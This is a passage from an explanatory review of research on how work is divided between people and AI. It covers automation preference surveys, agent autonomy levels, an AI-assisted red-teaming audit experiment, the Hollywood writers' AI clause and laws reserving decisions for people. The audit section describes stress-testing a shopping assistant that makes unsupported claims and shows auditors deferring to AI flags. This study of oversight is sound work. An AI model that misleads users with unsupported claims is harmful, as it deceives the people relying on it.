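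People also handled the output differently when more was at stake. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible matters and 13% of conversations about high-stakes ones. But the share in which they substantially reworked it fell from 60% for consequential tasks to 52% for high-stakes tasks, while the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose. Shao, Zhao and colleagues worry that people exercise less oversight where it matters most. The figures are weak evidence for this, because a patient who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis may have nothing to rewrite.

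The AI's classifications are also uncertain. For each measure, the researchers compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations, then revised the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because the instructions were revised to fit those ten conversations, the match doesn't establish how often the AI labels other conversations correctly.

Comparing wishes and behavior in the same people would be more informative. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) adapts the scale to 12 study tasks, such as debugging code and summarizing an article, and compares how much agency computer science students want with how they actually use AI.

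### Is AI coming for the enjoyable tasks?

Workers in the Stanford audit were somewhat less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI may be best suited to those same tasks.

In one survey, 202 US workers rated 171 tasks they knew well on 33 aspects of meaningful work, such as whether the task made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. In a separate part, the workers and 197 developers rated the traits that AI systems should have. The workers mostly wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while the developers leaned toward polite, strict and imaginative ones.

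To identify the tasks that AI is likely to affect, Ranjit and colleagues used an index that maps AI patents to task descriptions, and counted a task as "exposed" if it was in the top quarter. A patent shows that someone has invented something relevant to a task, but not that the invention works well, that an employer has bought it, or that it replaces the person instead of helping them. For example, an art director's layout work can be exposed even if she uses AI only to try more layouts, in which case she may lose none of her freedom.

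Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. Counseling a student, for example, was less exposed than drawing up an actuary's probability tables. The researchers reported differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale if they were statistically significant, so this is a tendency with many exceptions.

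Most of the ratings behind these results came from the language model GPT-4o, not from workers. The 171 tasks covered only 22 occupations, so Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the survey as if it were a worker in each of 512 occupations, which produced ratings for 10,131 tasks. They then checked its answers against the workers' in several ways.

As one check, the researchers tested whether adding the model as another rater increased agreement about the tasks. Agreement rose by 0.108, from 0.634 to 0.742, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they shuffled the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on the model's understanding of the tasks. The model's individual ratings differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on average, roughly as much as the workers' ratings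 differed from each other.

Random errors of that size would average out over thousands of tasks. But if the model's answers reflected a common stereotype, for instance that creative work makes people happy, the same mistake would recur across tasks. Having 10,131 tasks would then only make the mistaken result look more certain, and adding more simulated workers would not correct it.

The most important check repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone. Six of the seven differences held up, including those for happiness and freedom, but the one for creativity did not. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore depends on the model's ratings, while the claim about agency and happiness has some support from human ratings, though only for 171 tasks. The researchers also favored tasks with high estimated exposure when choosing what to ask about, which limits the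 comparison with unexposed work. The larger dataset is best used to find occupations where surveying real workers would be worthwhile.

Ghia and colleagues asked the same 202 workers whether tasks felt pointless, for example because they served only bureaucracy or appearances. The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point rise in desire for automation on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that AI would need less help with such tasks.

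Tasks that people find pointless may still be important to someone else. Preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents scored high, for example, but a client can lose money if nobody reads a contract properly. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can serve purposes like compliance and accountability. Workers' belief that these tasks need less human involvement has to be tested separately, since people may underestimate how much care a task takes when they want to be rid of it.

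### Keeping the final say

A question about "how much" of a task to automate combines several choices. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) distinguish four:

- **Execution:** how much of the work the AI does.
- **Collaboration:** how much the person stays involved.
- **Leadership:** how much the AI directs the activity.
- **Authority:** whether a person approves, reviews or can override important actions.

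Someone arranging a meeting might have AI contact everyone and find a time without her involvement, but still insist on confirming the appointment herself. She has delegated nearly all of the execution but kept the right to decide.

Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI each considered nine scenarios from a set of 45 covering work and everyday life. On a scale from 0 (AI does none of the task) to 4 (AI does all of it), the average level of AI involvement they wanted was 2.4 for travel, 1.96 for professional work and 1.5 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents wanted to hand over the whole task in 11% of the workplace scenarios.

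Trust was again the strongest predictor. After accounting for other factors, a one-point increase in trust was associated with nearly half a point more desired automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. How much collaboration people thought a task required wasn't clearly related to how much they wanted AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that involvement and automation aren't opposites. This is plausible, but their question about collaboration also asked what the task would need, so the answers are poor evidence of how involved people want to be.

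They also report that people preferred "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person keeps control of consequential decisions. One respondent wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to act autonomously but seek their approval for major changes.

These answers are clear, but there were few of them. The survey used rating scales for execution, collaboration and leadership but not for authority, so the evidence on authority comes from an open question about how people would like the AI to do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers, or about 190 of 2,156, explicitly mentioned human review, approval or override. The true share of people who want the final say could be much higher, since many may have taken it for granted. Or most people may not much mind who has the final say on something like confirming an appointment.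 A direct question would settle this, and it should be asked separately for decisions that are easy to reverse and decisions that are hard to reverse.

The scenarios were hypothetical, so a respondent could say that she would approve every major change without having to handle thirty approval requests in one afternoon. Also, 88% of respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

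### Five roles for the user

A person's authority depends on how the developer builds the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a developer can give an agent's user. It illustrates all five using the same AI model and tools and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| User's role | How the agent works | What the user can do |
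| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Summarizes articles or suggests code when the user wants help | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share, such as reading reports | Edit anything, keep the data analysis, or take over |
| Consultant | Plans and writes the report, asking for advice along the way | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not edit or take over |
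| Approver | Makes most decisions and stops only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Supply a password, or accept or reject the proposed format |
| Observer | Does everything itself | Read the activity log or press an emergency stop |

The roles resemble the older levels of automation, but they apply to a long piece of work with many decisions in it. They describe how much control the system gives the user, whereas a level on the Human Agency Scale, read literally, describes how much human help a task needs. The operator is therefore not equivalent to H5, nor the observer to H1, although the roles run in the opposite direction to the scale and these ends line up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang stress that the developer chooses how much control the user has, and that even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every step.

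The involvement a task needs from a professional can therefore differ from the role the software gives her. Suppose AI can't produce a good memorandum unless the lawyer chooses the arguments, which is H4. If her firm's software makes her an approver, she first sees the arguments in a finished draft, after her judgment was needed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that disengaged approvers may rubber-stamp the work. Even an attentive approver could miss a better argument that the draft leaves out.

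A mismatch in the other direction can be useful. If AI could write the memorandum alone, the firm could still make a junior lawyer the operator or a collaborator so that she learns to do it. The paper recommends both roles for people who are developing skills. It also says a person might be made an observer in some very complex tasks because intervening may make the result worse. Some medical imaging may be like this.

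"Equal partnership" is ambiguous in a similar way. A worker who chose H3 might be imagining a collaborator's role, in which she can rewrite any sentence, or a consultant's, in which the agent asks for her opinion and then does the rewriting. She would interact with the AI often in either role, but as a consultant she may be unable to change the work directly. Designers who follow a preference for H3 could build a system for either role.

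Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose "assisted evaluations" as a way to certify an agent's autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen standard, it tries again with a person who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. This would also measure how much help a task needs, which could replace guesses about the Human Agency Scale. Running the evaluation on a sample of the 844 tasks would update the experts' ratings from 2025 and show whether the experts or the workers had been closer.

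### When workers get what they asked for

Even a perfect measure of what workers want would be an incomplete guide to dividing work, because people can want an arrangement that leaves them worse off. In Yin's office writing experiment, for example, anyone choosing a method by how much participants enjoyed it would have chosen copying AI text, despite the loss of ownership and confidence.

Skills raise the same problem. Workers in the Stanford survey reported how closely a task was related to their core skills, but beginners may not know which dull tasks will teach them those skills. A junior radiologist and an experienced one might both gladly give up reading normal X-rays, but the junior needs the practice more. Neither the zones nor the Human Agency Scale distinguishes between the two radiologists.

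Workers' answers also depend on what they assume about their employer. Most who favored automation expected it to give them more time for valuable work. A worker who expected more work for the same pay, as happened to one of the Chinese illustrators, might have answered differently. Shao and colleagues note that some people may also hide their opinions because they fear for their jobs or think someone is watching.

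Workers seldom decide how an AI system will be set up. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies mostly measure what workers want AI to do, while people whose employers have already deployed it have to work within the authority and accountability arrangements that come with it. For example, a claims assessor who wanted the final say may get software that pays claims unless she objects in time. To learn whether workers' choices serve them well, researchers would have to let some workers choose how to divide tasks with AI, assign a division to the others, and compare the two groups' satisfaction and skills after several months.

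## AI auditing: a written division of labor put to the test

Surveys record how people say they want to divide work, and function allocation methods produce a plan for dividing it. In AI auditing, a research team wrote such a plan and then measured how people used it. The plan gave people the right to make every decision, but they seem to have left much of the judging to the AI.

An AI audit is a systematic search for failures in an AI product. In red teaming, one form of audit, testers act as attackers or difficult users and try to make the product misbehave. Suppose an auditor is testing an online shop's AI assistant, which recommends products. She asks about a charger, and the assistant confidently replies that the charger will power her laptop, although nothing in the listing supports this. She has to decide whether the reply is a failure, how serious it is and how to report it.

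Companies have good reasons to automate this work. People can't try everything a customer might type, and inventing or reading harmful material can distress them. But *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation can weaken testers' proficiency, agency and ability to adapt. For example, a tester who only approves an AI's test messages gets little practice at inventing her own and has less say in which harms the audit covers. The paper compares red teaming to content moderation, where people also judge harmful material alongside automated tools.

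The automated tools may also depend on the expertise they erode. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles for an automated tester, especially in a field with no existing data. If those experts lose practice, the next tool will start with worse examples. This argument is speculative, though, and Zhang and colleagues make theirs in a short essay, not an experiment.

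### Six activities

The Human-Agent Audit Collaboration workflow, which Park and colleagues published in September 2026, divides an audit into six activities and labels each one automated, augmented or reserved.

| Activity | Label | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore | Augmented | Proposes test messages, or "probes" | Sends, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Reserved | Nothing | Reads the product's replies and decides whether to continue |
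| Reflect | Augmented | Flags likely failures, with a type and a risk level | Confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Report | Augmented | Drafts a report | Edits and submits it |
| Synthesize | Automated | Groups the findings of many audits | Nothing |
| Review | Reserved | Nothing | Decides which findings matter |

An auditor does the first four activities. Practitioners responsible for the product do the review.

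Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit, an earlier workflow in which auditors supported each other, for instance by discussing their findings. In the new workflow, AI provides the support. To decide where to use it, the researchers held 15 consultation sessions over four months with three practitioners who had audited AI systems in e-commerce. Together they examined who should do each task and revised the roles to fit the practitioners' experience.

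The reasons for the augmented activities are sensible. An AI can suggest probes to people who have run out of ideas. It can also notice one harmful sentence in an otherwise reasonable reply, but models are unreliable at judging harm in context, so the auditor decides what is harmful. Auditors sometimes leave out valid findings because writing reports is tedious, so the AI drafts the reports. Park and colleagues present this as one possible division of the work.

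The plan reserves inspection for the auditor, so she reads each reply before the AI flags anything. But she doesn't have to record a verdict until she has seen the flag, so the flag can still influence her conclusion.

### Twelve minutes with AI and twelve without

In February 2026, 71 students from one US university course tested a simulated shopping assistant in class. Most had no experience of red teaming. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the AI's help and 12 minutes without it, and about half started with the AI. The researchers asked them to find as many failures as they could. The students chose products and types of failure to look for, sent probes that might produce those failures, and submitted reports.

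| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes sent by all students | 248 | 310 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Probes rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled with AI. Thirty students did better, but six did worse and 35 had no successful probes with or without it.

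Individual students also tried a wider range of tests with AI, using 32% more strategies on average. Some of this increase may come from sending more probes, which rose by 25%. The software also had instructions to use a different strategy for each of its three suggestions. As a group, the students had covered every strategy without AI, so the main gain was that more of them tried the rarer ones.

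Twenty-four students said the AI's suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not otherwise have imagined. Six, including one who began writing probes in the AI's style, said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. In a study of industry practitioners, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI suggestions prompted new ideas even when people didn't follow them strictly.

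The higher success rate is harder to interpret because it measures whether students thought their probes had succeeded. A language model extracted those opinions from the students' reflections and final reports, and no independent expert judged the shopping assistant's replies. In the assisted sessions, AI had drafted most of the final reports, so an AI that readily reported failures could raise the success rate even if the shopping assistant behaved no worse.

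Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted sessions and 4.4% in the unassisted ones. Park and colleagues suggest that students may have learned from the AI's examples, and some students said they had. But the assisted sessions also included the AI's flags and drafts, which could have raised the figure without any learning. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not separate better probes from changed judgments, and propose that experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help.

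### Who did the judging

The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns, where a turn is one probe and the reply to it. The student recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those 275 turns and the same severity in 222. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word.

The students could dismiss any flag and rewrite any report, so they had the right to decide throughout. In practice, reporting was nearly automated, with a person clicking "submit". One student felt more connected to the reports they had written alone, and said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

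Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to reason with and help that does part of the reasoning for them. A suggested probe is material, because the student still has to decide whether to use it and what to try next. With a flag on the charger reply, the AI has already judged whether anything is wrong, and the student decides only whether she objects to that judgment. "Augmented" covers both kinds. The contrast isn't perfect, since 33 of the 71 students used only the AI's probes, but 21 used none of them, whereas almost all the drafts were used unchanged.

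The match on failure types is weaker evidence than it looks. Students chose which types to look for before they began, and each suggested probe was tagged with a type, so they might often have named the same type as the AI without seeing its flag. The experiment doesn't show how often this would have happened.

Park and colleagues don't explain why the AI flagged 275 turns but only 51 assisted probes counted as successes. In at least 224 flagged turns, the student apparently concluded that the attack had failed, while usually recording the same failure type as the AI. Students may have rejected most of the flags but left the type unchanged, in which case they judged more independently than the matching types suggest. Or the model that read the reports may have applied a stricter standard for success than the AI that raised the flags. Neither explanation fits easily with the unedited drafts,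 which should have repeated the AI's verdict.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides cleaner evidence because its experiment measured what people would have decided without AI. In it, 410 online workers labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people reading each excerpt. When they saw no suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Workers could reject any label, and seeing the suggestions made them more confident but no faster.

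Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because the suggestions had moved people's labels toward the model's answers, not because the model had improved. An audit has the same problem if a company treats auditors' agreement with the AI's flags as proof that the flags are right.

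### Good drafts, little time and nothing at stake

Accepting the AI's work may sometimes have been right. A draft of three or four sentences about a short exchange may need no changes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI flags led people to recheck behavior they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless, and to detect the problem. Some of Park's students described similar catches. More disagreement with the AI isn't necessarily better. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice they overrode was correct about two-thirds of the time.

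Still, the flags were probably less reliable than the students' acceptance of them suggests. The AI reported failures in 89% of assisted turns, while students working alone reported success with about 4% of their probes. Better probes could explain some of the gap, but either the AI flagged many harmless replies or the unaided students missed many failures. Several students complained of false alarms.

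Time pressure probably mattered too. With AI, the average student sent between four and five probes in 12 minutes, which left less than three minutes to set up each test, read the reply, check the flag and deal with the report. The researchers had asked students to find failures, and time spent improving a report left less time for that. The result is still relevant to paid work, because many professionals review AI output under similar pressure.

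The students were also novices and faced no consequences if a report was wrong. An experienced auditor whose findings could delay a product launch might check more carefully, but experience and serious consequences don't guarantee careful checking. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have been right to accept many of its other ratings, so this figure also doesn't show how much they judged for themselves.

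The experiment can't show which part of the AI's help changed the students' judgments, because the suggestions, flags and drafts were all on together. Severity ratings might have risen because the flags included a risk level or because the suggested probes produced worse replies. Separating these effects would take eight versions of the system, one for each on/off combination of the three kinds of help.

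### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who work on evaluating or governing AI, all of them at or with the same e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, the practitioners tried the system and examined the students' findings, which a dashboard grouped by attack strategy, type of failure and product.

They couldn't act on a list of failures alone and wanted to know what the audit had covered and how each finding had come about. One asked who had taken part. Another wondered whether the failures came from the model itself or from a missing safety filter, which would need a different fix. A third wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair to see whether it still worked. For that, the system would need to save the whole sequence of messages and the versions of the AI involved.

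They also wanted to evaluate the auditing AI. They asked whether its attack strategies were current, and one worried that its probes would "converge upon averages". Another said of their profession, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Managing agents is a different job from finding failures, and it raises Zhang and colleagues' concern about expertise.

The practitioners prioritized findings differently. One looked at severity before frequency, while another would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. The AI may well have influenced the severity ratings, so although review is reserved for people, a practitioner who starts with the most severe findings may be following an order that the AI largely set.

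The dashboard shows both opinions when the auditor and the AI disagree. When they agree, the practitioner can't tell whether they reached the same conclusion separately or the auditor adopted the AI's. Two AI systems could also make the same mistake, even when they reach their conclusions separately. The shopping assistant and the AI that checked it both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A weakness shared by these models may lead the assistant to make an unsupported claim about a charger and the checker to leave it unflagged. An auditor who relies on the flags will then miss it.

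### Changes worth testing

The simplest change would be to have the auditor record her verdict, the failure type and the severity before she sees the AI's. She could then revise her answers, and the system would save both versions. Practitioners would know which findings had independent support, and researchers could measure how much the AI's flags change auditors' judgments.

There is some evidence that the order matters. In one of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people judged from witness testimony whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in one case in three. Across the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgment. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that AI summaries of product reviews influenced 278 participants more when they came before the reviews. Participants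 often underestimated this influence, so asking auditors whether the flags affected them would be a poor substitute for saving both answers.

Recording a verdict first has drawbacks. At 30 seconds per probe, it would have taken the students about two of their 12 minutes. It might also make auditors stubborn, since the clinicians who formed a view first became more independent of the AI but not necessarily more accurate.

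To test whether auditors judge better, researchers could give auditors conversations that experts have already assessed, with some false flags and some failures left unflagged. They would count how often auditors reject the false flags, keep the correct ones and find the unflagged failures. An auditor who rejected half of all flags at random would look independent but do badly on this test.

For reports, the auditor could write a sentence about what went wrong and have the AI put it into the standard format. Dietz (2026) describes a similar prototype in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A person first reads an AI system's answers and highlights or notes the information that matters. A language model then tidies the wording and looks for the same information in other answers, but it can't add criteria of its own. Dietz also warns that people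 without any support get tired, judge inconsistently and miss details. Nobody has yet tested whether the prototype improves judgment, but it resembles the collaborative office writing in which people kept their sense of ownership.

Another option is to ask the auditor a question before she sees the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan before reviewing its draft, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to bring no further benefit. In an audit, the equivalent might be to ask what the AI assumed about the shopper when it rated a reply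 as dangerous. Participants considered the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that asked its auditors which question they preferred might well choose the less effective one.

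## Contracts and laws that reserve tasks for people

The auditing experiment didn't make students read a report before they submitted it. A contract or law can impose such a duty and penalize people who ignore it. Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract with rules on AI in 2023, and California, the European Union and Illinois have since passed laws that require people to make or oversee certain decisions. The contract mainly protects writers' pay and credit, while the laws mainly protect patients and the public. Practitioners' own judgment is harder to protect, because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has used it.

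### The screenwriters' agreement

The Writers Guild of America, the union for US film and television writers, ended a strike in September 2023 by reaching an agreement with the studios. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), one fear behind the writers' demands was that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only for revision, which pays substantially less.

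*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the AI clause, Article 72. It starts from the principle that AI isn't a writer, so the text it produces isn't "literary material", the agreement's term for the scripts and other writing it covers. If a company gives a writer unpublished AI text as the basis for a script, it must tell her where the text came from. In addition:

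- The text doesn't count as "assigned material", meaning existing material that can lower her fee.
- It doesn't count as "source material", such as a novel that a film is based on, so it can't reduce her credit.
- The company can't use it to deny her "separated rights", which let the author of an original story keep some uses of it, such as publishing it as a book.

These protections cover only text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might therefore release an AI story as a cheap e-book and then hand it to a writer as source material. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule, but their intent would be hard to prove.

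A writer can use AI if the company consents. The company can't require her to use a program that writes script material, but it can require other software, such as a plagiarism detector.

The same AI-generated paragraph counts as literary material if the writer generated it with the studio's consent and put it in her script, but not if the studio generated it. When it does count, she has the same claim to credit as if she had written every word, even if she doesn't feel that the paragraph is hers.

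Article 72 of the Guild's agreement doesn't ban AI scripts. A studio may generate as many as it likes, but the agreement requires it to pay writers as if those scripts didn't exist. The Guild's summary states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which sounds like a ban on AI scripts.

### A writer handed an AI draft

One example in Article 72 involves a studio that has AI write a screenplay about a bank robbery, then hires a writer to revise it and gives her nothing else to work from. The studio must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an additional amount for working without assigned material. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise her version, it may pay him only the lower minimum for a rewrite, and her version counts when the credits are decided.

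The studio therefore saves nothing on minimum fees by starting with AI, which removes the incentive that writers feared. But a writer who normally earns well above the minimum has less protection, because the studio could offer her less than usual on the grounds that a draft already exists, as long as it still pays the minimum.

The agreement pays her as the first writer but doesn't give her the first writer's freedom to decide what happens in the film. The studio can't make her ask ChatGPT for a screenplay, but it can instruct her to base her work on one that an executive got from ChatGPT. She then sees a plot, characters and an order of scenes before she has thought of her own. Like translators whose clients impose a machine draft, her best protection may be to turn down the job.

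The scope of the duty to disclose is also uncertain. Article 72 applies it to text that a company gives a writer as the basis for her work, whereas *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, the Writers Guild of America West's guide for members, extends it to AI-generated notes. Suppose an executive has a chatbot criticize the robbery script and sends the writer the comments under his own name. She probably won't find out unless he tells her, and she would want to know because his own comments reflect what the buyer wants, while a chatbot's may not.

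Copyright gives studios their own reason to involve a person. Susan Abramovitch, of the law firm Gowling WLG, points out that most countries require a human author for copyright, so having a writer revise an AI draft may help a studio own the result. Article 72 also lets companies reject any use of AI that could endanger copyright. If courts began to protect purely AI-written scripts, studios would have less reason to hire a writer, and Article 72 would not require them to.

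### What changed in 2026

The current agreement runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about AI training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios did not agree to make such payments.

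Training matters to the writer of the robbery film because a system trained on her old scripts could produce the next draft she has to revise. Article 72 only preserves the Guild's right to argue that it is unlawful for studios to train AI on writers' material without permission, though Abramovitch described the 2023 agreement as preventing this. The 2026 rule covers only licenses, so a studio that trains a system for its own use apparently doesn't have to tell the Guild.

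The new agreement also sets a minimum of $57,500 for a high-budget film's "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. The writer with the AI draft should receive first-writer pay instead, but only if she knows AI wrote it. All her other protections also depend on disclosure. Passing off a whole AI screenplay as human work would be risky because the studio would have to name an author, but hiding the origin of an outline would be easier.

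Directors and actors negotiated different protections. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an update from Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the directors' 2026 agreement reinforces their creative authority over AI-generated footage. The actors' agreement sets up a bargaining process for producers who want to use a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play. The directors' clause comes closest to protecting control over the work itself, which the writers' clause mostly leaves to the studio.

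The Guild relies on writers to report AI use so that it can enforce its terms, and studios must meet with it at least twice a year if it asks. According to *Written By*, the Guild's magazine, the Guild has met with every major studio individually. The Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page last updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, letters and support for legislation, but no case against a studio under Article 72. The list covers policy work, so it may leave out disputes. On the same page, the Guild tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript would give the company written material for free.

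### Laws on therapy, health insurance and high-risk AI

Illinois has gone further than the Guild by banning AI from some tasks altogether. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, divides a licensed therapist's work roughly as follows.

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted support | Scheduling, reminders and billing; keeping records and therapy notes; finding outside services for a client |
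| Needs the therapist's review | Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations; analysis of anonymized data on clients' progress |
| Closed to AI | Therapeutic conversation with clients; independent therapeutic decisions; detecting emotions or mental states |

The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever AI does in the first two categories. Before AI can help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive a written explanation and consent to it. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the state can fine them up to $10,000 per violation. The law is less clear about general chatbots that people confide in but that aren't sold as therapy.

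The ban on detecting emotions shows how much can be lost by reserving a task for people. A therapist may not use software that estimates from a client's voice whether he is severely depressed, even if the software does this better than she can and she makes every decision herself. The ban prevents the software from steering her judgment, but also from alerting her to a warning sign she has missed.

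California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. When a health insurer reviews a treatment that a doctor has requested, a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision, taking into account the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. AI can still assemble the file. The Illinois law requires a therapist to review and approve an AI-written treatment plan, but SB 1120 also specifies what the reviewer must consider.

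Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively, but it reserves hardly any decisions for people. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so in hiring it protects applicants more than recruiters.

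As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 14 to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so employers can't safely rely on the original dates to tell when they have to comply.

### What an inspector can check

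| Rule | Easier to check | Harder to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers' agreement | Fees and screen credits | Whether an outline or a set of notes came from AI |
| Illinois therapy law | Whether a company advertises AI therapy | Whether a therapist thought about a treatment plan before approving it |
| California SB 1120 | Whether a licensed professional signed each refusal | Whether she considered the patient's circumstances |
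| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system has a working override | Whether the overseer would notice a mistake |

Three of the four entries in the last column concern judgment. A signature does not show whether a professional read the file before approving the decision. The auditing students submitted nearly all their AI-drafted reports unedited.

In 2023, before SB 1120 became law, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and patients sued. If the figure is right, doctors made every decision but had no time to consider a patient's history, and a law that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed this.

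Regulators could ask insurers to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation. An insurer could defeat the first measure by making reviewers keep a file open without reading it. The regulator could instead insert test cases with wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch, which would be harder to defeat.

### Giving workers a say in the tools

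Reserving a task fixes who does it before anyone knows how a particular tool will change the work. In Scandinavia, unions and researchers have tried since the 1970s to give workers influence over the tools themselves. The Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members analyze the planning systems employers were introducing. Later agreements gave workers' representatives a right to information about new computer systems and a part in decisions about them. Sweden's Co-Determination Act of 1976 requires employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, but the employer can still decide if the two sides don't agree.

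In the Nordic UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, researchers and newspaper graphic workers developed ideas for page-layout tools that would use typographers' skills instead of replacing them. They tried out the work with cardboard and plywood mock-ups before any software existed, so typographers could object to a step while it was still easy to change.

This approach suits AI because workers often know which dull-looking steps matter. Some of the interviewers, for example, found that note-taking mattered to them. Newer rules give workers less influence. The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to design it with them. More than 1,000 members of the Writers Guild of America East have signed a petition demanding, among other things, to take part in decisions about AI tools in their workplaces, according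 to the guild's *Artificial Intelligence*. SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) argues that workers' say should be binding.

Employers have a reasonable case for keeping the choice of when to use AI. AI changes faster than contracts do, and the current writers' agreement lasts until 2030. In software, agents took over some planning within about a year, so a clause written in 2025 that reserved planning for developers could already have been out of date. A fixed reservation can also keep people in a task that a machine does better, as it might for some chest X-rays, and patients then get worse care. An employer who is liable for the result also needs the authority to refuse a risky use of AI, as the studios did over copyright.

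These arguments are strongest for individual subtasks and weakest for pay. As AI gets better at coloring pictures, there is more reason to revisit who does the coloring. But the Chinese illustrator who drew much faster with AI was paid about the same, and no improvement in AI would have changed that. A contract could fix pay and decision rights for several years and leave the subtasks to regular negotiation. This arrangement would require a union or a works council, which most freelance translators and painters don't have.

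### When a machine could do the work

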